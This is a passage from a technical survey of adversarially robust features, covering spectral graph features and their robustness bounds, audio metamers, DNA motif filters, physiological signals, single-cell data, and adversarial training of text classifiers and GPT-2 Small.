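2. Join the pairs that are at most T apart, and write down L.
3. Find the eigenvectors with the k + 1 smallest eigenvalues and discard the constant one.
4. Use the i-th entries of the remaining k eigenvectors as the k feature values of point i.

### An example with six points

One example has data points at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 on a line, a radius of 0.5 and a threshold of 3. The first three points are all within 3 of each other, and so are the last three, but the two groups are more than 3 apart, so the graph is two separate triangles. Its Laplacian eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3.

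Any list that is constant on each triangle has a sum of zero. The second eigenvector is therefore 1/√6 (about 0.41) on one triangle and −1/√6 on the other, since the six squares must add up to 1. Rescaling to variance one, as in the earlier definitions, gives a feature that is +1 on one triangle and −1 on the other.

Moving each point by up to 0.5 changes the distance between any two points by at most 1. Points in the same triangle stay within 3 of each other, and points in different triangles stay at least 7 apart. No edge can appear or disappear, so no allowed perturbation changes the feature.

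This stops being true once the radius exceeds 1, because the adversary can then push 0 to the left and the other two points to the right until 0 has no neighbours. A threshold of 4.5 would protect the feature at any radius below 1.75, and no other threshold does better.

A single badly placed point can also ruin the feature. Suppose we add a point at 6 and keep the original threshold and radius. The adversary can move the new point to 5.5 and the point at 2 to 2.5, so that the new point joins the left group and its value is +0.33. The adversary can instead move the new point to 6.5 and the point at 10 to 9.5, so that it joins the right group and its value is −0.33.

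### The robustness guarantee

Theorem 1 of Garg and colleagues covers the cases between these extremes. Let F(X) be the list of feature values for the dataset X, and let X′ be any dataset made by moving each point by at most ε. Then

‖F(X) − F(X′)‖ ≤ 2√2 · √( (λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻) ),

after flipping the sign of one list if necessary. The flip is harmless when it applies to the whole dataset, since a linear classifier can flip its weights too.

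The eigenvalues with a minus superscript come from the graph with threshold T − 2ε, which contains only edges that no attack can remove. λ₂⁺ comes from the graph with threshold T + 2ε, which contains every edge that an attack can create. The numerator measures how much an attack can change the smallest achievable sum over edges, and the denominator measures how much worse the next independent feature is. If the second and third eigenvalues are nearly equal, two features are almost equally good, and a small perturbation can replace one with a mixture of both.

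The proof follows the same reasoning. The graph of X′ has all the edges of the smaller graph and none outside the larger one, so the second eigenvector of X′ has a sum of at most λ₂⁺ on the smaller graph. Any part of this eigenvector perpendicular to the smaller graph's second eigenvector adds at least λ₃⁻ to the sum per unit of squared length, so that part must be small if λ₃⁻ is large.

For the six points, the two thresholds are 2 and 4. Both graphs are still two triangles, so λ₂⁺ and λ₂⁻ are 0, λ₃⁻ is 3, and the bound is 0. With the extra point at 6, the smaller graph has three separate pieces, so λ₃⁻ is 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

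In general, the bound is informative only if the fraction under the root is below 1/4, because two unit vectors are never more than √2 apart once their signs agree. If the total change is at most δ, 99% of the n points change by no more than 10δ/√n. A typical feature value is about 1/√n, so δ must be well below 0.1 for most values to stay roughly the same.

Theorem 2 extends the guarantee to k features, up to an invertible linear transformation of those features. This helps when the data form more than two clusters. With ten well-separated clusters, the first ten eigenvalues are zero, so the second eigenvector alone is arbitrary. But the nine features from the second through tenth eigenvectors together identify the clusters, and the bound for them is zero.

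*Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization* (2025) proves that eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are also stable under random noise in the data if the gaps between those eigenvalues do not shrink too quickly.

### A limit on every possible feature

The graph also limits how robust any feature can be, however someone computes it. If two points are within ε of each other, an adversary can swap them, so a robust feature must give them similar values. Garg and colleagues divide the edges of the graph with threshold ε into groups in which no point appears twice, so that the adversary can make all the swaps in a group at once. If no point has more than d neighbours, d + 1 groups are enough. When the adversary can change the list of feature values by at most δ, each group adds at most δ² to the sum over edges. That sum is at least λ₂, so

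δ ≥ √( λ₂ / (d + 1) )

for every feature with mean zero and squares that add up to 1.

For six evenly spaced points, 0 to 5, and a radius of 1, λ₂ is 0.27 and d is 2, so an adversary can change any feature by at least 0.30. A feature proportional to position changes by up to 0.59, so a more robust feature may exist. For the original six points at radius 0.5, the graph with threshold 0.5 has no edges, so the lower bound is zero. It must be zero because there is a feature the adversary cannot change.

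Theorem 4 combines this limit with Theorem 1. If any feature changes by at most δ at radius ε, then the second eigenvector of the graph with threshold 2ε/3 changes, at radius ε/6, by at most

δ · √( 8(d + 1) / (λ₃ − λ₂) ),

where λ₂ and λ₃ now come from the graph with threshold ε/3. So if the computed feature is much more fragile than this, no robust feature exists at radius ε.

If the points form more than two connected groups at a threshold of ε/3, the gap is zero and the theorem gives no information. Real datasets are rarely dense enough to avoid this at the radii of interest, and Garg and colleagues describe the result as mainly theoretical. In the published reviews from NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018), one referee called the bounds very loose and questioned whether they were useful.

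### New points

The algorithm gives values only to points already in the graph. To evaluate a new point, Garg and colleagues add it to the graph, recompute the second eigenvector and take the new point's entry as its value. They choose the eigenvector's sign to best match the original, since otherwise the sign of the values could flip arbitrarily from one new point to the next.

They prove a bound like the one in Theorem 1 for this procedure, with 6√2 in place of 2√2, if the training set is large and the eigenvalue gap is usually wide. The bound limits the change in a single entry of the list, and each entry is about 0.01 in size for 10,000 points. For the bound to rule out a change from +0.01 to −0.01, the fraction under the root must be below about six millionths.

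The method works extremely well on one artificial dataset, from *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), whose two classes are points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres with radii 1 and, say, 1.3. Two random points are almost always about 1.41 apart if both are on the inner sphere, 1.84 if both are on the outer sphere, and 1.64 if they are on different spheres. If the method joins points less than 1.49 apart, it joins a new inner point to all the other inner points and a new outer point to no points at all. Moving the new point by up to 0.0375 almost never changes this.

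A nearest-neighbour classifier fails here because points on the outer sphere are closer to points on the inner sphere than to each other. *Adversarial Spheres* proves that if a classifier misclassifies even a small fixed fraction of a sphere, most points on that sphere are close to an error. The graph features avoid this problem because their error rate shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions.

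### Tests on handwritten digits

Garg and colleagues tested the features on MNIST, with 10,000 training images and 1,000 test images. They built a graph joining images within an L2 distance of 9. Some images had far more neighbours than others, so they used a scaled Laplacian that corrects for the difference, and took 20 of its eigenvectors. A linear classifier then predicted each image's digit from its 20 eigenvector values.

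A second version of the graph connected every pair of images with an edge of weight exp(−0.1 · distance²). This weight is 0.41 at a distance of 3 and 0.0003 at a distance of 9, so the edge weights reflect how close two images are, not just whether their distance passes a threshold. The comparison model was a PGD-trained network with one hidden layer of 200 units.

Garg and colleagues charted accuracy under attack. The weighted version was more accurate than the unweighted one, and it also beat the PGD-trained network once the perturbations were large enough.

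The second result is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacked images were made to fool the PGD-trained network, not the graph features. The graph features were therefore tested only against transferred attacks, which can be much weaker than direct ones. On a standard network, for example, Wu and colleagues' adapter withstood most transferred attacks but almost no direct ones. Garg and colleagues used transferred attacks because calculating gradients through the distances and eigenvectors takes a huge amount of computation, and they warned that stronger attacks might lower the accuracy. The unweighted graph also masks gradients, because a tiny change to an image usually adds or removes no edges, so a fair test would need an attack that doesn't use gradients.

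Garg and colleagues also tested whether the eigenvalues predict how hard a dataset is to defend. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, they adversarially trained a small network and attacked it directly at an L2 radius of 1. After they removed one outlier, the correlation between the bound and the error under attack was 0.52, so the bound accounts for about a quarter of the variation. One of the NIPS referees found the relationship unconvincing.

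### Robust features that predict nothing

Suppose the label in the six-point example is whether the number is even. Each triangle has two even points and one odd point. Multiplying the labels by the feature reverses the signs in one triangle, so the two triangles cancel and the usefulness ρ is exactly zero. The feature is perfectly robust in Garg and colleagues' sense but has a γ of zero. The digits probably worked well because images of the same digit tend to be close in pixel distance, but photographs of dogs need not be closer to each other than to photographs of trucks.

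*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) uses a related graph that joins two points if they have different labels and an adversary could move both to the same place. No classifier can get both points right under attack. With even and odd labels and a radius of 0.5, 0 and 1 can both move to 0.5, and 1 and 2 can both move to 1.5. The same happens in the other triangle, so every classifier gets at least two of the six points wrong under attack.

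Bhagoji and colleagues also compute the lowest possible cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. It is 0.64 here, only slightly below the 0.69 from guessing. For two-class problems from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, their algorithm finds this minimum in tens of seconds. Adversarially trained networks came close to the minimum at small radii, but their loss was further above it at larger ones. For someone who has labels, this limit is more relevant than the one in Theorem 4 because it concerns the prediction itself.

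### Larger datasets

The 11,000 digits already require about 60 million distances, and ImageNet's training set would require about 820 billion. Finding the eigenvectors is also a bottleneck, but a more manageable one if each point has few neighbours. *Scalable Out-of-Sample Extension of Graph Embeddings Using Deep Neural Networks* (2015) describes how reformulating the problem to find the largest eigenvalues instead of the smallest made graphs of 1.5 million nodes feasible. Earlier attempts had run out of memory at about 100,000 nodes.

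That work also trains a network to predict the eigenvector entries of new points, which avoids recomputing them. *SpecNet2* (2022) has the network learn the eigenvectors directly. However, Garg and colleagues' guarantee covers only the eigenvectors, not a network that approximates them. An adversary can attack this network like any other, so its features need the same tests as those of a robust model.

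Another way to avoid labels is to keep the features linear. In *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019), Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues look for a projection that preserves most of the data but that small perturbations can't move far. They converted each colour channel of CIFAR-10 into 1,024 frequency coefficients and found 200-dimensional projections that kept over 99% of the signal. An L∞ perturbation of the coefficients can move the projected data by 19 to 21 times the perturbation's size, compared with 32 times without the projection. The gain is modest, but the guarantee is exact and the method needs no graph. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020) applies the idea to existing representations, using a faster approximate search.

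### Graphs of a network's activations

Garg and colleagues suggested applying their approach to the middle layers of networks. Other researchers have mostly used such graphs to train or test networks, not to extract features. *Laplacian Networks* (2018) builds a graph from the activations of each layer and computes the sum over edges for the class labels. It penalises large changes in this sum from one layer to the next, so that no layer suddenly moves the classes much closer together or further apart. In experiments from *Graphs as Tools to Improve Deep Learning Methods* (2021), the penalty lowered a network's error under attack from 66% to 49%. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) claims improvements only against random perturbations and weak attacks, so the penalty cannot replace adversarial training.

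*SPADE* (2021) compares a graph of a model's inputs with a graph of its outputs. If two inputs are 1 apart and their outputs are 5 apart, the model has stretched the distance fivefold. The largest eigenvalue of a matrix made from the two graphs' Laplacians gives an upper limit on this stretching for all pairs of points in the graphs. *SALMAN* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the computation it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of texts. Both methods measure how fragile a model or an input is, but neither produces a new feature.

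Tsilivis and Kempe offer the closest counterpart for networks. They also use eigenvectors over data points, but replace distance with the similarity that a very wide network assigns to two inputs. Their leading features looked much alike across seven architectures. One seemed to capture an image's dominant colour and another its horizontal edges. Wide networks learn these leading, mostly robust features first and the fragile ones later. When Tsilivis and Kempe adversarially trained an ordinary network, its similarity measure changed quickly and then put much more weight on the 20 leading eigenvectors than in standard training. Adversarial training thus changed the leading features and made them more important, neither of which can happen with a fixed distance.

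### When to use distances instead of adversarial training

The method suits unlabeled datasets of up to tens of thousands of points where distance is meaningful, for example when each sample consists of a few calibrated measurements. It is most convenient when all the points are available at the start, because each point added later requires another eigenvector computation. Adversarial training is better for photographs, or for a predictor that must handle a stream of new inputs.

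The eigenvalues are worth computing first, because they show whether Theorem 1 guarantees anything at the chosen radius. If it does, and some labels are available, the next step is to measure ρ for each eigenvector. If the fraction under the root is above 1/4 for every reasonable threshold, the features may still be robust, but only a direct attack can test that.

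## Sound, physiological recordings and DNA

People can look at a visualised feature of a photo classifier and guess that it detects buckles, and they can judge speech by listening to it. But few could tell whether an altered brain recording still shows a seizure, and nobody can see at a glance whether a particular protein still binds to an altered DNA sequence. For such data, researchers need other ways to decide which changes are harmless and to check what a feature detects.

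### Which changes count as small

A two-second sound clip sampled 20,000 times per second is a waveform of 40,000 numbers. An adversary with an L∞ radius of 0.002 can change each number by up to 0.002, so its perturbation has an L2 length of at most 0.4. An L2 adversary with radius 0.5 can make any of these perturbations, and can also put its whole perturbation into a few samples, which would sound like a click.

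Neither norm accounts for how people hear. A listener may miss a hiss under a loud vowel but hear it clearly in a pause. One alternative is to perturb the cochleagram, which records the strength of each frequency band over time and imitates the inner ear's processing. Neighbouring bands overlap, though, so some perturbed cochleagrams don't correspond to any real sound.

Networks usually receive DNA in one-hot form, with four numbers per position, one each for A, C, G and T. Replacing a letter changes two of these numbers by 1, which is an L2 distance of 1.41. An L2 ball of radius 1 around a sequence therefore contains no other real sequence, only blends such as 80% A and 20% G. An adversary limited to real DNA needs a different perturbation set, such as replacing a few letters or shifting the whole window. Even one replacement can destroy a binding site and change the correct label.

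*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) applies smoothed perturbations to electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Without smoothing, an L∞ adversary can push neighbouring samples in opposite directions, so the signal no longer looks like a heartbeat. The smoothed perturbations were imperceptible but still made a network misclassify the heart rhythm.

### Model metamers

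In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks and people ignore the same differences between sounds. They used the inversion method described earlier to generate model metamers, artificial sounds or pictures that produce nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural one. They then tested whether people could recognise them. People recognised metamers from early layers but not from deep ones. Changing the architecture to reduce aliasing, the false patterns that arise when a network skips samples, made the sounds easier to recognise, except those from the deepest layers.

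Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) added adversarial training in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They trained a ResNet-50 and a nine-stage convolutional network, each with a fixed cochleagram stage in front, to name the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Each search for a metamer started from very quiet white noise and took 24,000 steps, with the maximum step length halved every 3,000. If the chosen layer ended in a ReLU, they set its gradient to 1 everywhere during the search so that units at zero could change. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the natural clip's far more closely than activations from random pairs of clips match each other, and if the network still named the same word.

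About 20 listeners per experiment chose from 793 words, so guessing would succeed 0.13% of the time. Recognition of metamers from standard networks fell sharply in the late layers. Adversarial training on waveforms improved recognition significantly in four of five networks, the exception being the ResNet-50 trained at an L2 radius of 1, twice the other L2 radius used. Training on cochleagram perturbations helped more than training on waveform perturbations for both architectures, but many late-layer metamers remained unrecognisable.

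Across 17 sound networks, robustness correlated with how recognisable the metamers were (r = 0.63), but this mostly reflected the difference between standard and adversarially trained networks. Among the adversarially trained ones, Feather and colleagues saw no clear relationship. The robustness scores are relative to each network's accuracy on natural sounds, so they don't show how much adversarial training reduced that accuracy.

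Random perturbations of the same size did not give the same benefit, as one would expect in so many dimensions. For a linear feature, a random perturbation of a 40,000-sample clip typically has only 1/200 of the effect of the worst perturbation of the same size. Stronger noise can at least improve robustness. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021), networks with noisy cochleagrams withstood attacks best at an intermediate noise level.

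The 2023 study also suggests a check that needs no listeners. When Feather and colleagues played each network's metamers to the other networks, the networks' average recognition closely tracked human recognition across 144 layers. Someone working with brain recordings could therefore train several networks and test whether they recognise each other's metamers. Nobody has shown that this works where people can't judge the signal, and networks trained on the same data may rely on the same misleading cue. A network that merely copies its input would also pass, so researchers would still need to measure usefulness separately.

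For pictures, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) also obtained recognisable metamers from late layers by matching the activations of several networks at once, while those from single networks remained unrecognisable.

### Matching DNA filters to known motifs

Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and help control genes. Each tends to bind to a pattern of about ten letters, called its motif. A position weight matrix gives how often each letter occurs at each position in the motif. *Translational Robustness of Neural Networks Trained for Transcription Factor Binding Site Classification*, by Pap and Megyeri, reproduces the matrix for the factor Sp1, in which the first letter is G in 49% of cases and the fourth is always C. Public databases contain many such matrices, so researchers can compare a network's features with known biology.

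*Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks* explains that each first-layer filter works much like one of these matrices, because it slides along the sequence and scores the letters at each position. *Genomics enters the deep learning era* describes how to read the motif from a filter:

1. Run the filter over every test sequence.
2. Cut out each stretch of letters where the filter's response exceeds a threshold.
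3. Count how often A, C, G and T occur at each position in these stretches.

One then searches a database for similar motifs. With 1,000 motifs and a 1% significance threshold, a meaningless filter would match about ten by chance, so the threshold has to account for the number of comparisons. It also helps to count matches to motifs of the proteins in the task separately, since a match to an unrelated motif doesn't show that the filter found the right signal.

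The main weakness of this method is that a network can spread a motif over several filters and layers. Koo Lab's *Interpretable Deep Learning for Regulatory Genomics* reports that the amount of downsampling between layers affects how well each layer learns motifs, and that activation functions that rise very steeply encourage clearer motifs. Match rates for a standard and a robust model can therefore be compared only if both have the same architecture.

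The best-known result on robust training for DNA uses attribution maps, which score how important each letter of a sequence is to a prediction. Koo, Qian and colleagues tested these maps on synthetic sequences in *Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics* (2019). Deeper networks made better predictions on new sequences but gave less interpretable maps. Regularisation, random noise in the data and adversarial training all made the maps significantly more interpretable, especially with small datasets. A more interpretable map does not imply that more filters match known motifs, because a network can split a motif among several filters and still give the right letters high scores.

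Adversarial training may not be necessary. Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, found that well-tuned conventional regularisation gave accurate predictions and interpretable maps, similar to those from more sophisticated methods. A fair test of adversarial training on DNA should therefore compare it with a carefully regularised network as well as a standard one. There is reasonably good evidence that robust training helps, but only weak evidence that the adversary itself matters.

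### Planted motifs and real mutations

Synthetic DNA makes these comparisons possible because the researcher knows where the signal is. *BaGGLS* (2025), for example, inserts real motifs into 35,000 random sequences of 500 letters each, according to a chosen rule, and trains five convolutional networks to detect the chosen set of motifs. A motif's score is the average absolute importance of its letters, scaled so that the scores within each sequence add up to 1.

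A simpler score is the share of the letters a map ranks highest that lie inside planted motifs. Three ten-letter motifs cover 6% of a 500-letter sequence, so a random map would get about 6%. A map with 24 of its 30 highest-ranked letters inside the motifs gets 80%.

Explanations are harder to evaluate on real DNA than on synthetic DNA because nobody knows every signal in it. *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data* (2022) avoids synthetic data by using point mutations, which replace single letters in real sequences. *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* measures whether the same patterns recur in the attribution maps of different sequences, which would suggest real motifs rather than random noise. On synthetic data, this consistency correlated strongly with the quality of the maps.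 A recurring artefact would also look consistent, so it is better to use both checks.

### Shifting the DNA window

Pap and Megyeri used an adversary that moves the window of DNA the network reads. Their smaller dataset has 101-letter sequences with the binding site near the middle. A network that reads 75 letters can start at up to 27 positions without losing the central region. The adversary tries them all and picks the one with the highest loss, so it finds the true worst case without gradients, and gradient masking is impossible.

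The table shows accuracy in telling sequences that the factor MafK binds from real sequences that it does not:

| Window used in training | Central window | Worst window |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 73.0% | 59.7% |
| Random | 73.4% | 62.1% |
| Worst | 72.4% | 68.5% |

Training on the worst window lowers performance here by less than a percentage point without an attack and raises it by almost nine points under attack. But for one Sp1 task with 75-letter windows, the network trained this way did no better than guessing.

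The apparent drop in performance also depends on the measure. The area under the ROC curve measures how well a model ranks bound sequences above unbound ones. On a larger dataset with 690 labels, training on the worst of 20 random shifts lowered this area only from 0.942 to 0.932. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when bound sequences are rare, fell from 0.317 to 0.226.

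Pap and Megyeri conclude that the networks use features that depend on position. That can't be the whole explanation for the smaller network, because it takes the maximum of each filter's responses over all positions, and moving a motif doesn't change that maximum, apart from edge effects. The adversary must mostly benefit from letters that enter or leave at the ends, so the network probably relies on the surrounding sequence too. Examining the learned features would test this, but Pap and Megyeri did not do so.

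### Heartbeats and brain waves

People read ECGs mainly from coarse features, such as the time between beats and the shape of the P wave, a small bump before each main beat. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* argues that these features change less under small perturbations and often have a known physical meaning. If so, a robust ECG model should rely on them more than a standard model does. One could test this by correlating the robust model's penultimate-layer features with measured beat intervals, without having to interpret synthetic heartbeats.

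Most of the available evidence is about accuracy instead. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), a review, describes a study by Hussein and colleagues on predicting epileptic seizures from EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. They attacked a classifier trained on a small amount of labelled EEG, then retrained it on both the original and attacked recordings. This improved accuracy and robustness on two public datasets. But *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (2024) reports that conventional robust training usually makes brain–computer interfaces clearly less accurate on unaltered EEG. The extra examples may have helped Hussein and colleagues because they had little labelled data.

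We can learn little from these results about what robust models detect in heart and brain recordings. A method from *Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps* (2022) could help. It averages saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of a recording affects the prediction, over all ECGs in a class. The averages can reveal confounding signals that are hard to see in a single recording. Comparing these averages for a standard and a robust network would be a natural next experiment.

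In some of this literature, "adversarial" refers to training against a second network rather than training on perturbed inputs. The second network, called a domain discriminator, is trained to identify which person or session a recording came from, and the main network learns features that prevent this. The resulting features may work for many people and still be fragile under perturbation, so such studies are not evidence about robust features in the sense used here.

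### Planted genes in simulated cells

The most direct planted-signal test of adversarial training uses gene activity data. In *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023) simulated the activity levels of 1,200 genes in 2,700 cells of nine types. The simulation included 65 predefined key genes. A standard classifier identified 98.2% of cells correctly, but its accuracy fell to as low as 30% under attack. After adversarial training, accuracy under attack was almost 100%.

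They then ranked genes with six interpretability methods and combined the top 20 from each by vote. For almost all cell types, the adversarially trained network recovered more key genes. As a baseline, a random list of 20 would contain about one of the 65.

Sadria and colleagues made 2,700 adversarial cells by attacking the original classifier and added them to the training data. If the test attack also targeted that classifier, the robustness figure may be much too high. They chose a perturbation size that lowered accuracy but left the overall clusters of cells intact, which doesn't establish how large the perturbations are compared with measurement error.

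They also applied the method to 18,231 real cells from the mouse hippocampus. Of the 59 genes they list as most important, 50 have a known role in the relevant cell type or in nerve cell development. Because this criterion is lenient for brain tissue and there is no count from a standard network for comparison, the results on simulated cells are the stronger evidence.

### A procedure for a new kind of signal

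For a signal that nobody has studied this way, a reasonable procedure is:

1. **Choose the invariances.** List changes that can't alter the correct label, such as sensor noise, slow drift or a small shift in time. If there are only a few possibilities, let the adversary try them all.
2. **Measure the noise.** Record the same source twice. The standard deviation of the difference, divided by √2, estimates the noise in one recording.
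3. **Plant two signals.** Add a known pattern that should survive the allowed changes to half of the recordings, and a fragile decoy to the same half. Label the recordings by whether they contain the signals.
4. **Train comparison models.** Use the same architecture for standard, well-regularised, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks.
5. **Test recovery.** Vary the pattern and the decoy independently in new recordings. A recovered feature should follow the pattern and ignore the decoy.
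6. **Weaken the pattern until recovery fails.** This shows how faint a signal the method can miss, although real signals may be harder to find than planted ones.

An example shows why the radius needs care. Suppose a ten-second ECG has 2,500 samples, each with independent noise of 0.02 millivolts (mV). The pattern is a bump 0.1 mV high that lasts 25 samples. The decoy is a 60 Hz hum with an amplitude of 0.01 mV, like faint interference from the mains. The table gives ρ and γ for a linear feature that matches each shape exactly:

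| | Bump | Hum |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (ρ) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| L∞ radius 0.04 mV (γ) | 0.20 | −9.1 |
| L2 radius 0.2 mV (γ) | 0.20 | −0.13 |
| L2 radius 1 mV (γ) | −3.0 | −4.6 |

Setting the radius to the typical L2 length of the noise, 1 mV, makes even the bump non-robust, although the bump is five times as high as the noise in each sample. The noise is spread over 2,500 directions and changes the bump feature by only about 0.02 mV, whereas an adversary can change it by the full 1 mV.

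An L∞ radius of 0.04 mV, twice the noise, separates the two signals much more clearly. At 0.06 mV, three times the noise, the bump would no longer be robust, because the adversary could shrink a real bump to 0.04 mV and add a 0.06 mV bump where there was none.

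## Text and tables

An adversary can change an ECG sample by as little as 0.04 mV, but words are discrete and can't be shifted by a small numerical amount. Tables often mix continuous and discrete values. A loan application might include an income, which the applicant can exaggerate slightly, and a postcode, which the applicant can only replace with another. A single norm and radius therefore rarely describe what an adversary can do to such data.

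### Changing words or their vectors

The most direct perturbation set for text is word substitutions. Suppose each word in a 20-word review has five acceptable synonyms. If the adversary may replace up to three words, there are 147,351 possible versions, and a program can check them all. If it may replace all 20, there are about 3.7 quadrillion, so an attack can search only some of them.

Choosing the list of synonyms takes judgement, because a word that fits one sentence may change the meaning of another. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) also notes that language models are very sensitive to tokenisation, the way they split text into words and pieces of words (tokens). One misspelt letter can turn a familiar token into several unusual ones.

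In a model that adds up one weight per word, if "superb" has a weight of 2.0 and "fine" has 0.3, replacing "superb" with "fine" lowers the score by 1.7. If the weights were equal, the swap would have no effect, so a feature that withstands substitutions should respond to what the synonyms have in common. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (2022) uses this idea in a method called FLAT, which brings the importance of a word and its substitute closer together where adversarial examples reveal a weakness. Giving all synonyms the same importance did not improve predictions, perhaps because "superb" is stronger praise than "fine".

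The alternative is to perturb the embeddings, which are the vectors a language model looks up for each token. PGD can move embeddings in small steps, just as it moves pixels. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as much more efficient than searching for changes to the text. It also describes MixAT, a method that adds some token-level attacks and takes about as long to run. However, a perturbed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any token.

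Some theory suggests that the protection carries over to real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies a simplified version of the transformer, the network behind most language models. It proves an upper limit on the model's error under attacks on the input, and this limit falls as the radius of the embedding attack used in training grows. This makes the carry-over plausible, but a real model still needs testing with real substitutions.

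### Standard and robust versions of GPT-2 Small

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested whether embedding attacks during training make a language model's features easier to extract. Elimadi trained one standard version and six adversarial versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights. All seven started from the published weights and trained on the same 1 billion tokens of web text in the same order, so differences between them should come mainly from the adversary.

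Each adversarial version minimised a weighted average of the loss on ordinary and attacked text, with 20% or 50% of the weight on attacked text. The attack took ten PGD steps and could move each embedding by an L2 distance of up to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding length. Even the largest limit is small compared with the distance between two words' embeddings, which is 141% of the average length if both are of average length and perpendicular.

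To check for gradient masking, Elimadi compared each model's loss on held-out text under a one-step and a ten-step attack, and rejected any adversarial version for which the two losses differed by more than 0.10. Four of the six passed. An earlier model, trained from scratch with a one-step attack, would have failed this check, with a loss of 1.20 under the attack it had trained on and 24.70 under ten steps.

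For the main comparison, Elimadi chose the most robust of the four versions that passed. The ten-step attack raised this version's loss by 0.362 and the standard version's by 1.642. The attack therefore divided the typical probability of the correct next token by 1.4 for the robust version and by 5.2 for the standard one.

The main task was to identify a name. Given "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to", the model should continue with "Anna". The standard version preferred the right name in 99.6% of 1,000 prompts and the robust version in 99.4%, so a difference in their features can't simply reflect a difference in skill. The main results were:

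| Measure | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error | 1.1601 | 1.1293 |
| Autoencoder features active on the name task | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Features that account for 90% of the estimated effect on the name task | 343 | 276 |
| Connections needed for 70% faithfulness | 512 | 1,000 |
| Connections needed for 85% faithfulness | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Connections needed for 90% faithfulness | 4,000 | 1,000 |
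| Connections needed for 95% faithfulness | 16,000 | 2,000 |
| Score on a year-comparison task | 0.671 | 0.442 |

Each sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few dictionary entries, had 12,288 entries and used an average of 32 per token. Reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model, and this held across three random starts of each autoencoder. As with the robust image networks of Gorton and Lewis, the lower error does not necessarily mean less superposition, because Elimadi also found that the robust model's activations vary along fewer main directions.

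The count of active features is more useful for extraction. Someone who wants to explain how the model picks a name has 26% fewer features to inspect, and this also held for all three random starts. But each model has its own dictionary, so the counts don't show which features disappeared.

The connections in the table form a circuit, a part of the network that performs the task by itself. Elimadi ranked all 32,491 connections between the model's components by their estimated effect and kept the top ones. The remaining connections carried the values they would have had with the two names swapped. Faithfulness is 0% if every connection carries swapped values and 100% if none does.

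The robust model has no advantage at 85% faithfulness or below, and at 70% it needs a larger circuit than the standard model. The fourfold gap at 90% is less abrupt than it looks, because Elimadi tested only 16 circuit sizes. With 1,000 connections, the robust circuit is 91% faithful and the standard circuit 87%, but the standard circuit then improves so slowly that it needs up to 4,000 connections to reach 90%.

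The gap at 95% is less certain. The robust circuit reaches 97% with 2,000 connections, drops to 92% with 4,000, and stays above 95% only with 8,000 or more, half the standard model's 16,000. The result at 90% held for all four versions that passed the masking check and for another pair of models trained on different web text. But each circuit measurement used a single set of 200 prompts, with no estimate of sampling error.

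In the year-comparison task, the model continues a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17". Its score is the probability it gives to years after 32 minus the probability it gives to other years. The score fell from 0.671 to 0.442 in the robust version, and more robust versions generally scored lower. Perhaps the attack blurs the small differences between the embeddings of neighbouring years, but nobody has tested this. The robust model also had fewer active features on this task (360 compared with 563), which may just mean that it does the task worse.

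The study is therefore good evidence that adversarial training can make a language model easier to decompose, at least for one task that both versions do almost perfectly. It is not evidence that the extracted features predict labels better. Elimadi did not fit a predictor to them, measure their ρ or γ, or attack the model with real word substitutions.

### Robust text classifiers

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) limited how much information a text classifier could pass on, to try to keep robust features and drop non-robust ones. On two sets of film reviews and one of news articles, the classifier was more accurate under attack than all the earlier defences they compared it with, and it lost almost no accuracy on ordinary text.

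More recent work looks for the fragile parts of a classifier. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) attacked classifiers that detect abusive comments, then used activation patching to find which attention heads, the components that pass information between words, were responsible for the errors. Activation patching copies a component's activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the prediction changes. Setting the vulnerable heads to zero raised accuracy under attack and preserved accuracy on ordinary comments. *I-GUARD* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) instead retrained the small share of weights that contributed most to the errors, which improved robustness on English text and on text that mixes Hindi and English.

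Both methods can locate some of a text model's weaknesses, but removing one weak component may leave others, so the edited model needs to be tested with a new attack.

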